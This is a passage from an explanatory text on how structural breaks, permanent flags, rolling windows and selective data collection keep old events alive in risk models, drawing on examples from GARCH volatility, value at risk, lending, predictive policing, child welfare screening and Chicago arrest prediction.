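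Failing to reject a unit root doesn't establish that there is one, since these tests often fail to reject it in records of this length even when it is absent. The search tests can also make the opposite error. Their null hypothesis is a unit root without a break, so a break can lead them to reject a unit root that is present. In 1997, Robin Lumsdaine and David Papell allowed for two breaks and rejected the unit root in five of the 13 series.

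The number of US series that Perron reclassified correctly is therefore still uncertain. But he was right that one neglected break is enough to make temporary shocks look permanent, because this follows from the mathematics.

### Volatility that seems never to settle

Financial models face the same problem with the size of price movements. Daily returns on shares are hard to predict, but large movements tend to follow large movements. The standard model of this is *GARCH*, short for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity. In its basic form, today's variance σ²ₜ is

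σ²ₜ = ω + αε²ₜ₋₁ + βσ²ₜ₋₁,

a constant plus a share α of yesterday's squared surprise and a share β of yesterday's variance. The sum α + β is the persistence. If a shock lifts the variance above its long-run average, the expected excess shrinks by the factor α + β each day. At 0.73, half of it is gone in about two days. At 0.99, that takes 69 days.

A break can push α + β close to 1 even when it leaves only a modest correlation between squared returns. For example, 2,500 days of independent returns whose standard deviation triples during a 250-day crisis would have no persistence in volatility within either regime. Over the whole record, though, squared returns on neighbouring days would have a correlation of 0.24, because both days usually belong to the same regime. This is also true of days further apart, so the correlation falls by only about 0.5% with each extra day between them. In a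 GARCH model the correlation is multiplied by α + β for each extra day, so matching this slow decline requires α + β of about 0.995.

Francis Diebold suggested in 1986 that regime changes might explain the high persistence estimates in published work. Lamoureux and Lastrapes (1990), in *Persistence in variance, structural change, and the GARCH model*, used daily stock returns and simulations to confirm that ignoring such changes can overstate persistence. Krämer and Tameze Azamo (2006) summarise later proofs in *Structural Change and long memory in the GARCH(1,1)-model*. In 2004 Thomas Mikosch and Cătălin Stărică proved for one estimation method that the estimate of α + β comes arbitrarily close to 1 as the difference in variance between regimes grows. In 2005 Hillebrand proved a similar result for maximum likelihood, the usual method, when the number of breaks is fixed and the regimes grow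 ever longer. The argument in Hillebrand's 2004 paper treats the daily variances as observed, and the paper relies on simulations for the practical case in which the model has to estimate them.

Krämer and Tameze Azamo showed that a shift in the average return can have the same effect. In their simulations the true persistence was 0.6, and the estimate rose rapidly towards 1 as they increased the size of a single shift in the middle of the sample. They also collected published estimates from daily data:

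| Data | Days in sample | Estimated persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 stocks, 1980–84 (Lamoureux and Lastrapes) | 358 | 0.728 |
| S&P index, 1953–56 (Mikosch and Stărică) | 750 | 0.831 |
| Six exchange rates against the dollar, 1980–85 | 1,245 | 0.943 to 0.990 |

In samples of 2,000 days or more, the estimates were almost indistinguishable from 1. The samples cover different assets and periods, so the trend could have other causes. But a comparison across time scales also points to breaks. Estimates from about 3,000 hourly observations, which cover only a few months, were between 0.4 and 0.7, while those from about 500 monthly observations, which cover four decades, were above 0.9. If one unchanging process had a daily persistence of 0.97, its hourly persistence would be closer to 1 and its monthly persistence would be only about 0.53. The published estimates are instead higher for monthly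 data than for hourly data, as we would expect if longer periods contain more breaks.

Estimates of persistence also fall when researchers split a sample at sensible dates, and forecasts have been less accurate than high persistence should allow. This doesn't prove that volatility shocks fade quickly. Hillebrand accepts that some series may be highly persistent, but argues that researchers can't establish this with an autoregressive model until they have checked for breaks.

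### Long memory or rare breaks?

Some economists responded with models in which shocks fade, but very slowly. In an ordinary autoregression, the correlation between values k days apart shrinks like φᵏ. In a *long-memory* model, it shrinks like k²ᵐ⁻¹, where the memory parameter m is 0 for short memory and 1 for a unit root. With m at 0.4, the correlation at 100 days is still 40% of its value at one day, whereas in an autoregression with φ at 0.9 it is practically zero.

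A short-memory series with a few breaks can produce a similar pattern. In the lender's 1,000-day record, the correlation is still 0.62 between values ten days apart and 0.31 between values fifty days apart, although the daily shocks have no memory.

Diebold and Inoue (1999), in *Long Memory and Structural Change*, simulated series that switched at random between two levels, then applied a standard test for long memory that should give a false positive about 5% of the time. When the series had a 5% chance of switching each period, the test found long memory in 24% of samples of 2,500 observations, and the rate fell as the samples grew. When the chance was 0.1%, so that a typical sample contained two or three switches, it found long memory in 90% of samples. Rare switches look like long memory because, unlike frequent ones, they don't average out over the sample. *Long Memory and Regime Switching*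 (2001), the published version, states that the confusion persists even as the record becomes infinitely long, provided switches remain rare enough.

Diebold and Inoue conclude from this that, in the conditions they studied, long memory and structural change are "effectively different labels for the same phenomenon", and they see little value in calling one true and the other spurious. They argue that even if breaks generated the data, a long-memory model may be a convenient summary that forecasts well.

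Rea, Oxley and Reale (2009), in *A New Procedure for Discriminating Between Long Memory and Shifting Means Alternatives*, argue that it matters whether volatility has long memory or shifting means, because the answer can change an option's price. They cite simulations in which call options on the S&P 500 were worth much more if volatility had long memory than if it did not. They also think the two explanations can be told apart, because a series with constant long memory should show about the same memory in any stretch, whereas noise with breaks should show almost none between the breaks. They tested this on ten years of daily volatility for 16 large US stocks and rejected constant long memory for 15.

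One older test rejected a constant memory parameter for 11 of the stocks and another rejected it for only one, so the result depends heavily on the method. A rejection shows only that the memory parameter changed over time, not that volatility has no memory between breaks.

The choice of model matters little for forecasting while the level doesn't shift. Gabriel and Martins compared seven models of Portuguese inflation in *On the forecasting ability of ARFIMA models when infrequent breaks occur*. Over the last four quarters of their data, a calm period, a long-memory model had the second-lowest squared error, 0.281, compared with 0.242 for the best model.

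The choice of model matters more after a shift. Gabriel and Martins simulated 100 observations whose average rose from 1 to 2 halfway through, with noise of variance 1, and forecast the next 16. When the average stayed at 2, the simplest long-memory model had a mean squared error of 3.09, compared with 1.07 for a model that uses a weighted average of recent values. When the average fell back to 1 halfway through the forecast period, the long-memory model had the lower error over the remaining steps, 1.46 compared with 2.05.

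These numbers make long memory look weaker than it is. At the sixteenth step, the long-memory model's squared error was 4.26 if the true level was 2, 1.66 if it was 1 and 8.86 if it was 3. These errors imply an average forecast of about 0.2, which is below both levels in the training data. The forecasting rule in the paper has no constant term, so its forecasts drift towards zero. A long-memory model that drifted back towards the record's average of 1.5 would have a squared error of roughly 1.25 whether the true level was 1 or 2. Its error would still be higher than the recent average's if the shift lasted, though by much less, and lower if the old level returned.

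The explanations differ most in their forecasts after the next ordinary shock. Suppose the lender's region has one bad day, long after the refinery has reopened. If the closure was a break, the lender should expect a normal count the next day. A long-memory model fitted to the same 1,000 days would forecast extra late payments for weeks, and a lender using it would set aside money for losses that don't occur.

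## How do records, windows and decisions keep an old event alive?

Even with a perfect fitting procedure, the refinery closure could keep affecting a lender's risk estimates for years. This can happen because of how a feature is defined, how many days of history a calculation uses, or which loans the lender chooses to make.

### Flags that never switch off

Many databases record whether something has *ever* happened, such as whether a borrower has ever missed a payment or a parent has ever been in jail. A flag like this can change from no to yes but never back, and a lifetime count can only go up.

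The flag becomes less predictive as it ages. Suppose 12% of borrowers who missed a payment in the past year will pay late, compared with 2% of everyone else, including those who missed one longer ago. If a lender trains its model just after the closure, when nearly every flag is recent, the model will predict a 12% risk for borrowers with the flag. Five years later it still predicts 12% for the same people, although their risk is now 2%.

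Retraining corrects the average but creates a different error. If there are now ten borrowers with an old flag for every one with a fresh flag, the group's average risk is (10 × 2% + 12%)/11, or 2.9%. The retrained model predicts 2.9% for all eleven, which is nearly right for the ten with old flags but far too low for the one with a fresh flag. Recording the months since the last missed payment would avoid both errors.

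Some public agencies use such flags in decisions about families. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for reports of suspected child neglect. The model estimates the chance that the county will place a child in foster care within two years and converts that estimate to a score from 1 to 20. A call screener considers the score when deciding whether to investigate. In 2023, the county had to investigate if anyone in a household with a child under 16 scored 18 or more, unless a supervisor overrode the requirement.

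Samant, Shemtov and colleagues (2023), from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, audited the tool in *The Devil is in the Details*. They had the weights of the version in use in July 2021 and the county's referral records from 2010 to 2014. The model included several "ever in" features, which covered the county jail, juvenile probation and eligibility for public benefits. The jail flag applied regardless of the charge or whether it led to a conviction. *Not magic*, a 2023 Associated Press investigation by Ho and Burke, adds that the tool has counted records from when a parent was a minor.

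The flags were common, especially in households where the county had recorded at least one person as Black:

| Flag on someone in the household | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Ever in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Ever on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Ever eligible for at least one public benefit | 97% | 80% |

Larger families are more likely to include someone with a flag. If each person independently had a 20% chance of having one, 20% of single-person referrals and 67% of five-person referrals would include a flag.

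The audit team then retrained the model without these flags, and its AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. For every thousand pairs of one child who was later removed from home and one who was not, the retrained model ranked about two fewer pairs correctly. Among referrals with five or more people, the original model would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without the flags, the gap was 15.6 points, about nine-tenths as large.

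These results are good evidence that the county could drop the flags and rank children almost equally well, but weaker evidence that the flags are stale. The AUC would also stay nearly unchanged if other features carried the same information. The test referrals came from the same years as the training referrals, so the comparison can't show whether the flags lost predictive value after those years. A test for staleness would compare families with old records to families with recent ones. The model already contained one feature of the kind this test requires, the number of days since a parent last used behavioural health services.

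The ACLU team asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 but had received none by the time the audit was published. A county spokesman also did not answer detailed questions from Ho and Burke about such critiques. In April 2026 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services listed published replies to two earlier critiques on its website, but none to the audit. The department argues more generally that decisions should draw on as much information as possible, and that the tool uses only records social workers can already see. The county also says it has removed some variables over time, including welfare benefits.

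Better evidence in the county's favour comes from comparing decisions before and after it introduced the tool. *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) summarises this work by Stanford researchers. The gap between Black and white children shrank by 32% for investigations and disappeared for removals within six months, though neither change was statistically significant. A separate study of the county found significant reductions of 46% for investigations and 73% for removals within three months. These studies compare the tool with the county's earlier practice, while the audit compares it with a version that lacks the flags. The tool could therefore have narrowed the racial gap even if removing the flags would narrow it further.

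By the time of the audit, the county had moved to a newer version, which the audit team believed kept several of the same design choices. At the end of October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services still said on its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page that the tool was in use.

Staff don't always follow such scores. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they often said the algorithm relied too much on historical data, and they were unlikely to change their decision to match the score. But they paid attention to very high and very low scores.

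### When a crash leaves the window

When a model uses only recent data, every record eventually drops out, but the risk estimate can change abruptly when one does. The best-known example is *value at risk*, the loss that a bank's portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, often 1%. A 1996 amendment to the Basel Accord, an international agreement on bank capital, used this figure to set the capital that banks must hold against market losses.

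Many banks calculate value at risk by *historical simulation*. They take today's portfolio, work out what it would have gained or lost on each of the past 250 trading days (about a year), and rank the results. Since 1% of 250 is 2.5, the value at risk is the third-worst loss.

Suppose a portfolio's three worst daily losses in an ordinary year are 2.5%, 2.3% and 2.0%. A crash then causes losses of 8%, 7% and 6% on three consecutive days.

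| Crash days so far | Three largest losses in the window | Value at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5%, 2.3%, 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 8%, 2.5%, 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 8%, 7%, 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 8%, 7%, 6% | 6.0% |

The value at risk barely moves after the two worst days. It jumps to 6% after the third and stays there for 248 trading days, however calm the market becomes. Then the first crash day drops out of the window and the value at risk falls to 2.5%, even though nothing has happened that day. Risk managers call this the *ghost effect*. A longer window changes the timing but doesn't remove the effect. With 1,000 days, the value at risk is the tenth-worst loss, so the crash would need ten very bad days to have its full effect, which would then last about four years.

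Pritsker (2001), in *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation*, found the slow response in real data. On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell further than on any day in the preceding year. The next day, the value at risk of a portfolio holding the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was almost unchanged. This was because the crash had turned the old second-worst loss into the third-worst, and the old second-worst and third-worst losses were nearly the same size.

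A variant by Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw gives recent days more weight. Each day's weight is a fixed fraction, such as 0.99 or 0.97, of the next day's. With either fraction, the newest day has a weight of more than 1%, so a record loss immediately becomes the value at risk, as it did in 1987. A faster decay can make a crash last longer in the figure, because the newest day starts with more weight. At 0.99, it starts at 1.09%, and a single crash day can set the value at risk by itself for nine days before its weight drops below 1%. At 0.97, it starts at 3% and can set the value at risk for 37 days.

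Both methods also ignore large gains. Pritsker considered a trader who had bet against the S&P 500 and made a huge profit on the day of the crash. The market had become riskier for this trader too, but neither method raised the value at risk until prices partly recovered and the trader lost money.

The figure can rise only after a loss larger than itself, which happens on 1% of days if the figure is correct to begin with. In the GARCH model of volatility, when variance is at its long-run average, true risk rises after any movement of more than one standard deviation in either direction, which happens on about 32% of days. Historical simulation therefore misses the increase on about 31 of those 32 days. Most of the missed increases are modest, averaging about 5.5% for the British pound against the dollar, but several can accumulate before the figure rises.

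To measure the accumulated error, Pritsker simulated 200 years of daily returns for each of several exchange rates, using GARCH models fitted to real data, so the true risk was known. The typical error was about a quarter of the true value at risk. For the pound, the correlation between historical simulation's errors 50 days apart was still about 0.5. The method overstated risk slightly more often than it understated it, and by larger amounts. However, in one stretch of about 50 trading days, the true risk was 40% to 100% above the estimate.

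A bank might not notice any of this. In the simulations, losses exceeded the value at risk on about 1.5% of days, close to the intended 1%, because periods of overstatement and understatement roughly cancelled out. A bank could also check whether the days with excess losses cluster together, but that test is weak. For the variant with a fraction of 0.97, Pritsker calculated that the test would need about 37 years of daily data.

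*Filtered historical simulation*, which Barone-Adesi, Giannopoulos and Vosper introduced in 1999, rescales past returns to current volatility before reusing them. It first fits a volatility model, such as GARCH, and divides each past return by the standard deviation the model gives for that day. A 6% loss on a day with a standard deviation of 3% becomes a shock of 2 standard deviations. The method then multiplies the shock by today's standard deviation, so the same crash day counts as a 2% loss if today's standard deviation is 1% and as an 8% loss if it is 4%. For a ten-day forecast, it simulates thousands of ten-day paths, drawing past shocks at random and updating the volatility after each one.

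This removes most of the ghost effect, because the level of risk no longer depends mainly on which days are in the window. Large gains also raise the estimated volatility. But Pritsker warns that two years of daily data may contain too few extreme shocks for an accurate 1% figure over ten days, and that the method needs further work when the correlations between assets change. The method also depends on the volatility model's estimate of persistence, which can be too high if the model neglects a break. The crash's effect would then fade gradually, but more slowly than it should.

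### Learning from one bad result

In all the cases so far, new data keep arriving whatever the model predicts. But a lender's decisions can prevent it from collecting the data that would correct its mistakes.

Suppose a lender makes one trial loan in each of 100 new districts, and the true late-payment rate in every district is 10%. About ten of the trial loans are repaid late. The lender never lends in those districts again, so their late-payment rate in its records stays at 100%. It makes 100 more loans in each of the other districts, about 90 in all, and their recorded rate settles near 10%.

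The average estimate across districts is about 19%, almost twice the true rate of 10%. But about 910 of the lender's 9,100 loans are late, which is also 10%, so its overall results don't reveal the problem. Overestimates of risk persist because they stop the lending that would correct them, while underestimates lead to more loans, which correct them.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. The bad results in the example were due to chance, but a temporary event would have the same effect. If the trial loans had coincided with the refinery closure, the lender might have left the worst-hit districts and never seen them recover.

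The bias can arise even when a learner doesn't avoid an option completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner tries an option whose payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After two tries, the learner tries it ten more times if the average payoff so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. Ten more tries would bring an average of +1 down to an expected 2/12, or 0.17, while one more try would bring an average of −1 up to only an expected −2/3. Across many learners, the mean of the final averages is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with an average below zero.

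Accounting for sample size doesn't fully solve this. Denrell proves that learners who correctly apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, are unbiased on average. But if they sample more after good results, and both the payoffs and their prior beliefs follow bell curves, most still end up with estimates below the prior average, while a minority end up far enough above it to balance them out. This skew disappears if learners keep sampling long enough, but a lender that has stopped lending is no longer sampling.

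Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the effect, because the learner doesn't give up on an option so quickly. But the learner also spends longer on options that really are bad.

### Refused loans

A lender sees repayment only from the people it lends to. In the original refinery example, the lender kept lending everywhere, so it had 33 quiet months to learn that fuel prices no longer mattered. Suppose instead that, from month 4 on, it had refused loans in any district where the fuel price was 3 or more units above average.

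For a district at that threshold, the flexible model predicted late payments of 3.47 units rather than the closure-era 6, because 42% of the records at that price came from quiet months. Under the refusal policy, the lender would have no quiet-month records at that price. The model would predict 6, and retraining on new loans would never lower the prediction, because none of them would come from such districts. Collecting more data or using a shorter window wouldn't help either, because once the closure left the window, the lender would have no outcomes for high-priced districts.

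Refusing loans can also make existing knowledge less useful. Meyer and Zwiebel (2007), in *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, model a decision-maker who learns more with each opportunity accepted but returns to a baseline level of information after each rejection. A lender like this who came back to a district after refusing loans there would know little more about it than a newcomer.

### Patrols that follow their own records

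Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers find some crimes because they are present, and residents report others. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses what happens when records of the crimes officers discover go back into the software.

In their basic model, one officer covers areas A and B. An urn contains a ball for each past record, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, returns it and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. The officer finds crimes at that area's true rate, and the model leaves out any deterrent effect of patrols.

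If the two areas have the same crime rate, patrols in the urn model don't tend towards an equal split. The long-run share of patrols in A follows a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape here depends only on the starting records. With one ball of each colour at the start, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If an old crime wave has left 60 records in A and 40 in B, the long-run share in A averages 60% and usually settles within about ten points of that, even though the areas are now equally safe. Patrols add records to each area in proportion to the records it already has, so the old imbalance remains.

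If the rates differ even slightly, the model eventually sends every patrol to the area with more crime, but this takes a very long time when the rates are close. With rates of 10% and 11%, the 10% area's records grow roughly as the 10/11 power of the other area's. If both start with 100 records, the 11% area reaches a 90% share only after trillions of recorded crimes. On any realistic timescale, patrols would mostly follow the historical records.

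Ensign and colleagues also simulated drug policing in Oakland, California, using police records and estimates of drug use from public health data. They compared the two areas with the most past records, which had 609 and 379. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but in the simulation it eventually received all of them. They also compared the first area with a randomly chosen one that had 7 records. The first area had 99% of the two areas' records but only 61% of their estimated drug use.

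In these simulations, each record had a 1% chance of being deleted after every round. Deleting records this way would help with a permanent jail flag, but here the new records that replaced them came from wherever the patrols had gone. The researchers saw a related problem when they simulated PredPol, a commercial system, and retrained it each day on the previous 180 days of records. Its patrol shares varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the correct level.

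Reports from residents reduce the error because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula in the paper gives the first Oakland area a long-run share of about 60%, only three percentage points too high. This assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in both areas. Ensign and colleagues call that assumption generous and cite evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

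Their correction is to discard some of the discovered crimes. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, the software has a 90% chance of dropping each crime that officers discover in A and a 10% chance of dropping each one they discover in B. If crime rates are equal, A then contributes records in proportion to 0.9 × 0.1 and B in proportion to 0.1 × 0.9, so the two areas contribute equally on average. With this change, both the urn and PredPol fluctuated around the correct shares in the simulations, though PredPol's results remained noisy. The correction adjusts for the probability of a patrol in each area, but it can't repair records in which officers or residents notice the same crime more often in one place than another.

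Child welfare models can combine this kind of feedback with records that never expire. The ACLU audit points out that the Allegheny tool predicts whether the county will remove a child, a decision the tool's score can influence. *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing*, published in Defector, reports that the city's model counts a family's past involvement with the child welfare agency even when the agency did not find abuse or neglect. A family that the agency once investigated without result can therefore get more attention the next time someone reports it.

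## What happened when crime fell but risk scores did not follow?

The audit of the Allegheny tool couldn't show whether the model's predictions had gone out of date. Checking that requires data on people born later than those in the training data, with the same features measured at the same ages. A long-running study of Chicago children has such data. Its youngest members grew up while crime and arrests were falling, and models trained on the older members overestimated the youngest members' risk of arrest by more than half.

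### Two generations in Chicago

The Project on Human Development in Chicago Neighborhoods began in the mid-1990s with a representative sample of the city's children, from newborns to 18-year-olds. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) used data on 1,057 of these children. The older cohort was born between 1979 and 1988, and the younger cohort in the mid-1990s.

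The researchers trained models on the older cohort to predict whether police would arrest a person between ages 17 and 24. They then applied the models, unchanged, to the younger cohort. The older cohort passed through those ages between 1996 and 2012, and the younger between about 2011 and 2020. The arrest data came from Illinois state records.

Each model used one of two sets of features. The smaller set had six: sex, race, self-control in adolescence, whether the family received welfare, the caregiver's marital status and how recently the caregiver's family had immigrated. The larger set had 35, including household income, aggression, parents' education, neighbourhood poverty and neighbourhood violent crime.

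Montana and colleagues used each feature set to fit models with four methods: plain logistic regression, ridge regression, the *lasso* (a shrinkage penalty that can set a feature's weight to exactly zero) and a *random forest* (which averages many decision trees). Every combination of feature set and method overpredicted arrests in the younger cohort. The detailed results are for plain logistic regression with six features and the lasso with 35.

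### How a slope of 0.53 becomes an overprediction of 89%

To check the predictions, Montana and colleagues regressed the outcome y (1 for an arrest, 0 for none) on the predicted probability p, using a line through the origin. The slope of that line, the *calibration slope*, is the sum of py divided by the sum of p². It is 1 if arrests match the predictions at every level of risk. For the older cohort, the slope was 0.97 with six features and 0.99 with 35. For the younger cohort, it was 0.53 with six features and 0.64 with 35.

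A slope of 0.53 means that there were about 0.53 arrested people for every one the model predicted. Of 100 people with a predicted risk of 40%, police would arrest about 21. The prediction is 1/0.53, or 1.89, times the actual rate, which makes it 89% too high. For the 35-feature model, 1/0.64 is 1.56, an overprediction of 56%. (Measured against the predictions instead, the actual rates were 47% and 36% lower.)

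The 89% can differ from the gap between the average prediction and the average arrest rate because the slope weights each person by p², the square of their predicted risk. Someone with a predicted risk of 60% counts nine times as much as someone with a predicted risk of 20%. The slope can also be below 1 when the average prediction is correct. For example, if everyone's true risk is 25% but a model predicts 10% for half the group and 40% for the other half, the slope is 0.74. A low slope can mean that predictions are too high overall, too spread out, or both.

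Most of the error in Chicago seems to come from predictions that were too high overall. Robert Sampson, a sociologist and co-author of the study, says in the Harvard Gazette's *New factor in predicting who becomes criminal* (2026) that the oldest cohort's arrest rate at age 20 was double the youngest cohort's. If everyone's risk had halved and nothing else had changed, the slope would have been about 0.5.

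None of the six features records the year. A boy with low self-control from a poor family would get the same predicted risk whether he turned 17 in 1998 or in 2012, if his other features were the same.

### Did the models still rank people correctly?

A model can overestimate everyone's risk and still rank people correctly. The six-feature model's AUC fell from 0.726 on the older cohort to 0.669 on the younger one, and the 35-feature model's fell from 0.730 to 0.712. The smaller model therefore ordered 57 fewer pairs correctly per thousand, and the larger model 18 fewer. Part of the decline may be ordinary overfitting. An agency that monitored only the 35-feature model's AUC would have noticed little change, although the model's predictions were 56% too high.

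Montana and colleagues also ranked the younger cohort with models trained on that cohort, and compared these rankings with those from models trained on the older cohort. On average, only 53% of the people in the riskiest quarter of one ranking were also in the riskiest quarter of the other. Random rankings would give 25%. Across the eight combinations of method and feature set, the overlap ranged from 44% to 64%. When the eight models' rankings of the older cohort were compared with one another, the overlap ranged from 65% to 98%. The researchers concluded that the lower figures came from the change of generation, not the choice of model.

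That comparison isn't conclusive, because the models that agreed were all trained on the same people. Two models trained on different samples from one generation would also disagree, especially if the samples were small. The younger cohort was only about a third of the 1,057, judging by the shares in a related study of the same sample. The lowest overlap, 44%, came from plain logistic regression with 35 features, which is very prone to fitting noise in a group that size. The lasso, which guards against this, used the same 35 features and had the highest overlap. So the study gives strong evidence that the old models overestimated risk, but weaker evidence that they picked out the wrong people.

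If everyone's risk halves, a feature can still distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk people, even though every prediction is too high. Self-control is an example. In *Marked by Time* (2026), a book based on the same Chicago project, Sampson found that people born in the 1980s with high self-control had the same arrest rate at age 20 as people born in the 1990s with low self-control. Within each cohort, though, people with low self-control were still much more likely to have been arrested. Self-control isn't stale as a feature, but a given level of it now implies a lower risk. Montana and colleagues found that the links between arrest and some other features had changed, so scaling down every prediction by the same factor would not fully correct the models.

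The level of risk also matters outside court. Montana and colleagues cite the Perry Preschool Program, whose participants were born around 1960, just before a long rise in crime. Economists estimated that its benefits, including less crime, were more than seven times its costs. If the crime rate were half as high among children born later, a programme that prevented the same proportion of crimes would prevent half as many.

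### Race and earlier arrests

Montana and colleagues checked whether the overprediction came from one racial group or from people who were unlikely to be arrested. The table gives calibration slopes for the younger cohort, with the overprediction each one implies.

| Group or change to the model | Six features | 35 features |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.53 (89%) | 0.64 (56%) |
| White and other participants | 0.45 (122%) | 0.56 (79%) |
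| Black participants | 0.60 (67%) | 0.70 (43%) |
| Latino participants | 0.49 (104%) | 0.62 (61%) |
| Everyone, with arrest at 17 or 18 added as a feature | 0.60 (67%) | 0.74 (35%) |

On the older cohort, the slopes for all three racial groups were between 0.95 and 1.1, so the models had been well calibrated for each group before the change of generation. The error is therefore unlikely to be a form of racial bias, though the models could still have been racially biased. If officers arrest Black teenagers more readily for the same behaviour, a model can predict their arrests accurately and still exaggerate how much their behaviour differs from that of other teenagers.

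The proportional error was smallest for Black participants. In an essay for Vital City, Sampson writes that arrest rates fell most for the most disadvantaged, particularly poor Black youth. Both can be true if the larger fall was in percentage points. For example, a drop from 60% to 36% is 24 points, with a slope of 0.60, while a drop from 30% to 13.5% is 16.5 points, with a slope of 0.45.

When the models used arrest at 17 or 18 as a feature to predict arrest from 19 to 24, instead of predicting arrest from 17 to 24 without it, the error shrank but most of it remained. The feature probably helped partly because early arrests fell along with later ones, so fewer people got the higher prediction that goes with an early arrest. Results were similar when the researchers used arrests from 17 to 21 to predict arrests from 22 to 24, a shorter period closer to what courts use. The overprediction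 also remained among people with very low self-control and among the quarter with the highest predicted risk.

### Less crime or fewer arrests?

An arrest depends on what a person does and on what the police do about it. Sampson told the Harvard Gazette that drug arrests in Chicago fell by 70% between 1995 and 2021 while drug use stayed flat. In his Vital City essay, he put the fall at 90% by 2020. Either way, the models might have learned from a period when police arrested far more people for drugs.

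Montana and colleagues got nearly identical slopes when they left out drug arrests, so drug policing alone doesn't explain the result. Other changes in policing could still explain some of it, because the data included arrests for public disorder, which Sampson says fell by over 90%. Montana and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same sample in which changes in behaviour and in policing contributed about equally to the gap between cohorts.

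Evidence from California suggests that behaviour really changed. The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) studied arrests for violent felonies, where police have less discretion and the state's recent reforms had no direct effect. Among people aged 18 to 22, the arrest rate fell from 1,712 per 100,000 in 1994 to 840 in 2019, while it rose among people in their late thirties and older. People born in 1993 or later had arrest rates 20% to 25% below those of earlier generations.

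This also changed how age relates to risk. For decades, 18-year-olds in California had higher rates than people aged 25, 30 or 35. Their rate fell below that of 25-year-olds by 2012, 30-year-olds by 2014 and 35-year-olds by 2016. A model trained on the earlier decades would treat being 18 as a sign of high risk when it had become a sign of relatively low risk. Unlike self-control in Chicago, age no longer ranked people correctly by risk, at least for violent felonies in the general population.

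PPIC thinks the most likely explanation is that recent generations commit fewer crimes, not that people now offend most at a later age. If so, the old pattern could return once these generations make up every age group, and a model retrained in 2019 to treat youth as a sign of low risk would then be wrong. PPIC suggests including birth year in risk tools.

### People who are already in court

The Chicago sample represents the general population, but courts use risk tools on people who have already been arrested. The error could be smaller in court. When arrests become rarer, the people who still get arrested may be those with the most persistent problems, whose risk of another arrest may not have fallen as much.

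*Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (Neil, Sampson and Nagin, 2021) divided the same 1,057 people into three groups by their pattern of arrests from age 10 to 33. The share with a moderate number of arrests fell from 21% in the older cohort to 8.6% in the younger. The share with many arrests fell only from 4.9% to 3.7%, a difference that was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for background. In California, the number of arrests per arrested person rose by about 5%.

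However, the change also affected the high-arrest group. Differences in arrest rates within the groups, almost all in the high-arrest group, accounted for nearly a third of the overall gap between cohorts from age 17 to 24. At most, we can say that court tools trained on an earlier generation probably overpredict too, but perhaps by less than 56% or 89%. Montana and colleagues call for the same test on people with arrest or conviction records.

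Old models will not always overpredict, because a tool trained when crime was low would underpredict when crime rose again. Major types of arrest in Chicago fell by at least two-thirds from the 1990s, but Montana and colleagues note that many of these trends later flattened or reversed. Gun homicides rose sharply in 2016 and 2021, when the younger cohort was in its early and mid-twenties, but by early 2026 Sampson was citing record falls in murder.

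### Zombie predictions

A change in court rules can also make a risk tool out of date, even if crime stays the same. In *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson discuss *pretrial* tools, which estimate whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again while waiting for trial. When they wrote, many US states had recently changed their bail systems to keep fewer people in jail. They argue that tools trained on cases from before such reforms make "zombie predictions", which may systematically overestimate risk because they can't account for the ways the reforms reduce it.

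Suppose that 20% of defendants with a certain record used to miss a court date, and that the rate falls to 14% after the court starts sending reminders. A tool trained on the old cases still predicts 20%, which is 43% too high. Adding a feature for reminders wouldn't help, because nobody in the old cases received one. The model can't estimate their effect until enough new cases have finished.

The argument correctly describes what a model can learn, but whether real tools overestimate risk depends on what the reforms did. New York State, which abolished money bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies on 1 January 2020, provides some evidence. Ropac and Rempel (2023), in *Does New York's Bail Reform Law Impact Recidivism?*, tested the effect on re-arrest in New York City without a randomised experiment. According to a summary by their research centre, the Data Collaborative for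 Justice, release under the reform reduced re-arrest, especially among people with no arrest in the previous two years, but increased it among people with a recent arrest for a violent felony.

A tool trained before the reform would therefore tend to overestimate risk for people with no recent arrest, as Koepke and Robinson expected, but underestimate it for people with a recent violent felony arrest. Lowering every score would correct the overestimates but make the underestimates worse.

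The average effect also seems modest. Davis Vanguard's *New York Bail Reform Reduces Recidivism, Study Finds* (2025) gives later figures from the same centre. The re-arrest rate was 53% under the reform and 56% without it, and the felony re-arrest rate was 30% and 33%. A tool that was accurate before the reform would then overpredict re-arrest by about 6% and felony re-arrest by 10%, far less than the errors in Chicago. In the suburbs and upstate, the reform had almost no effect on re-arrest in cases where judges could still set bail.

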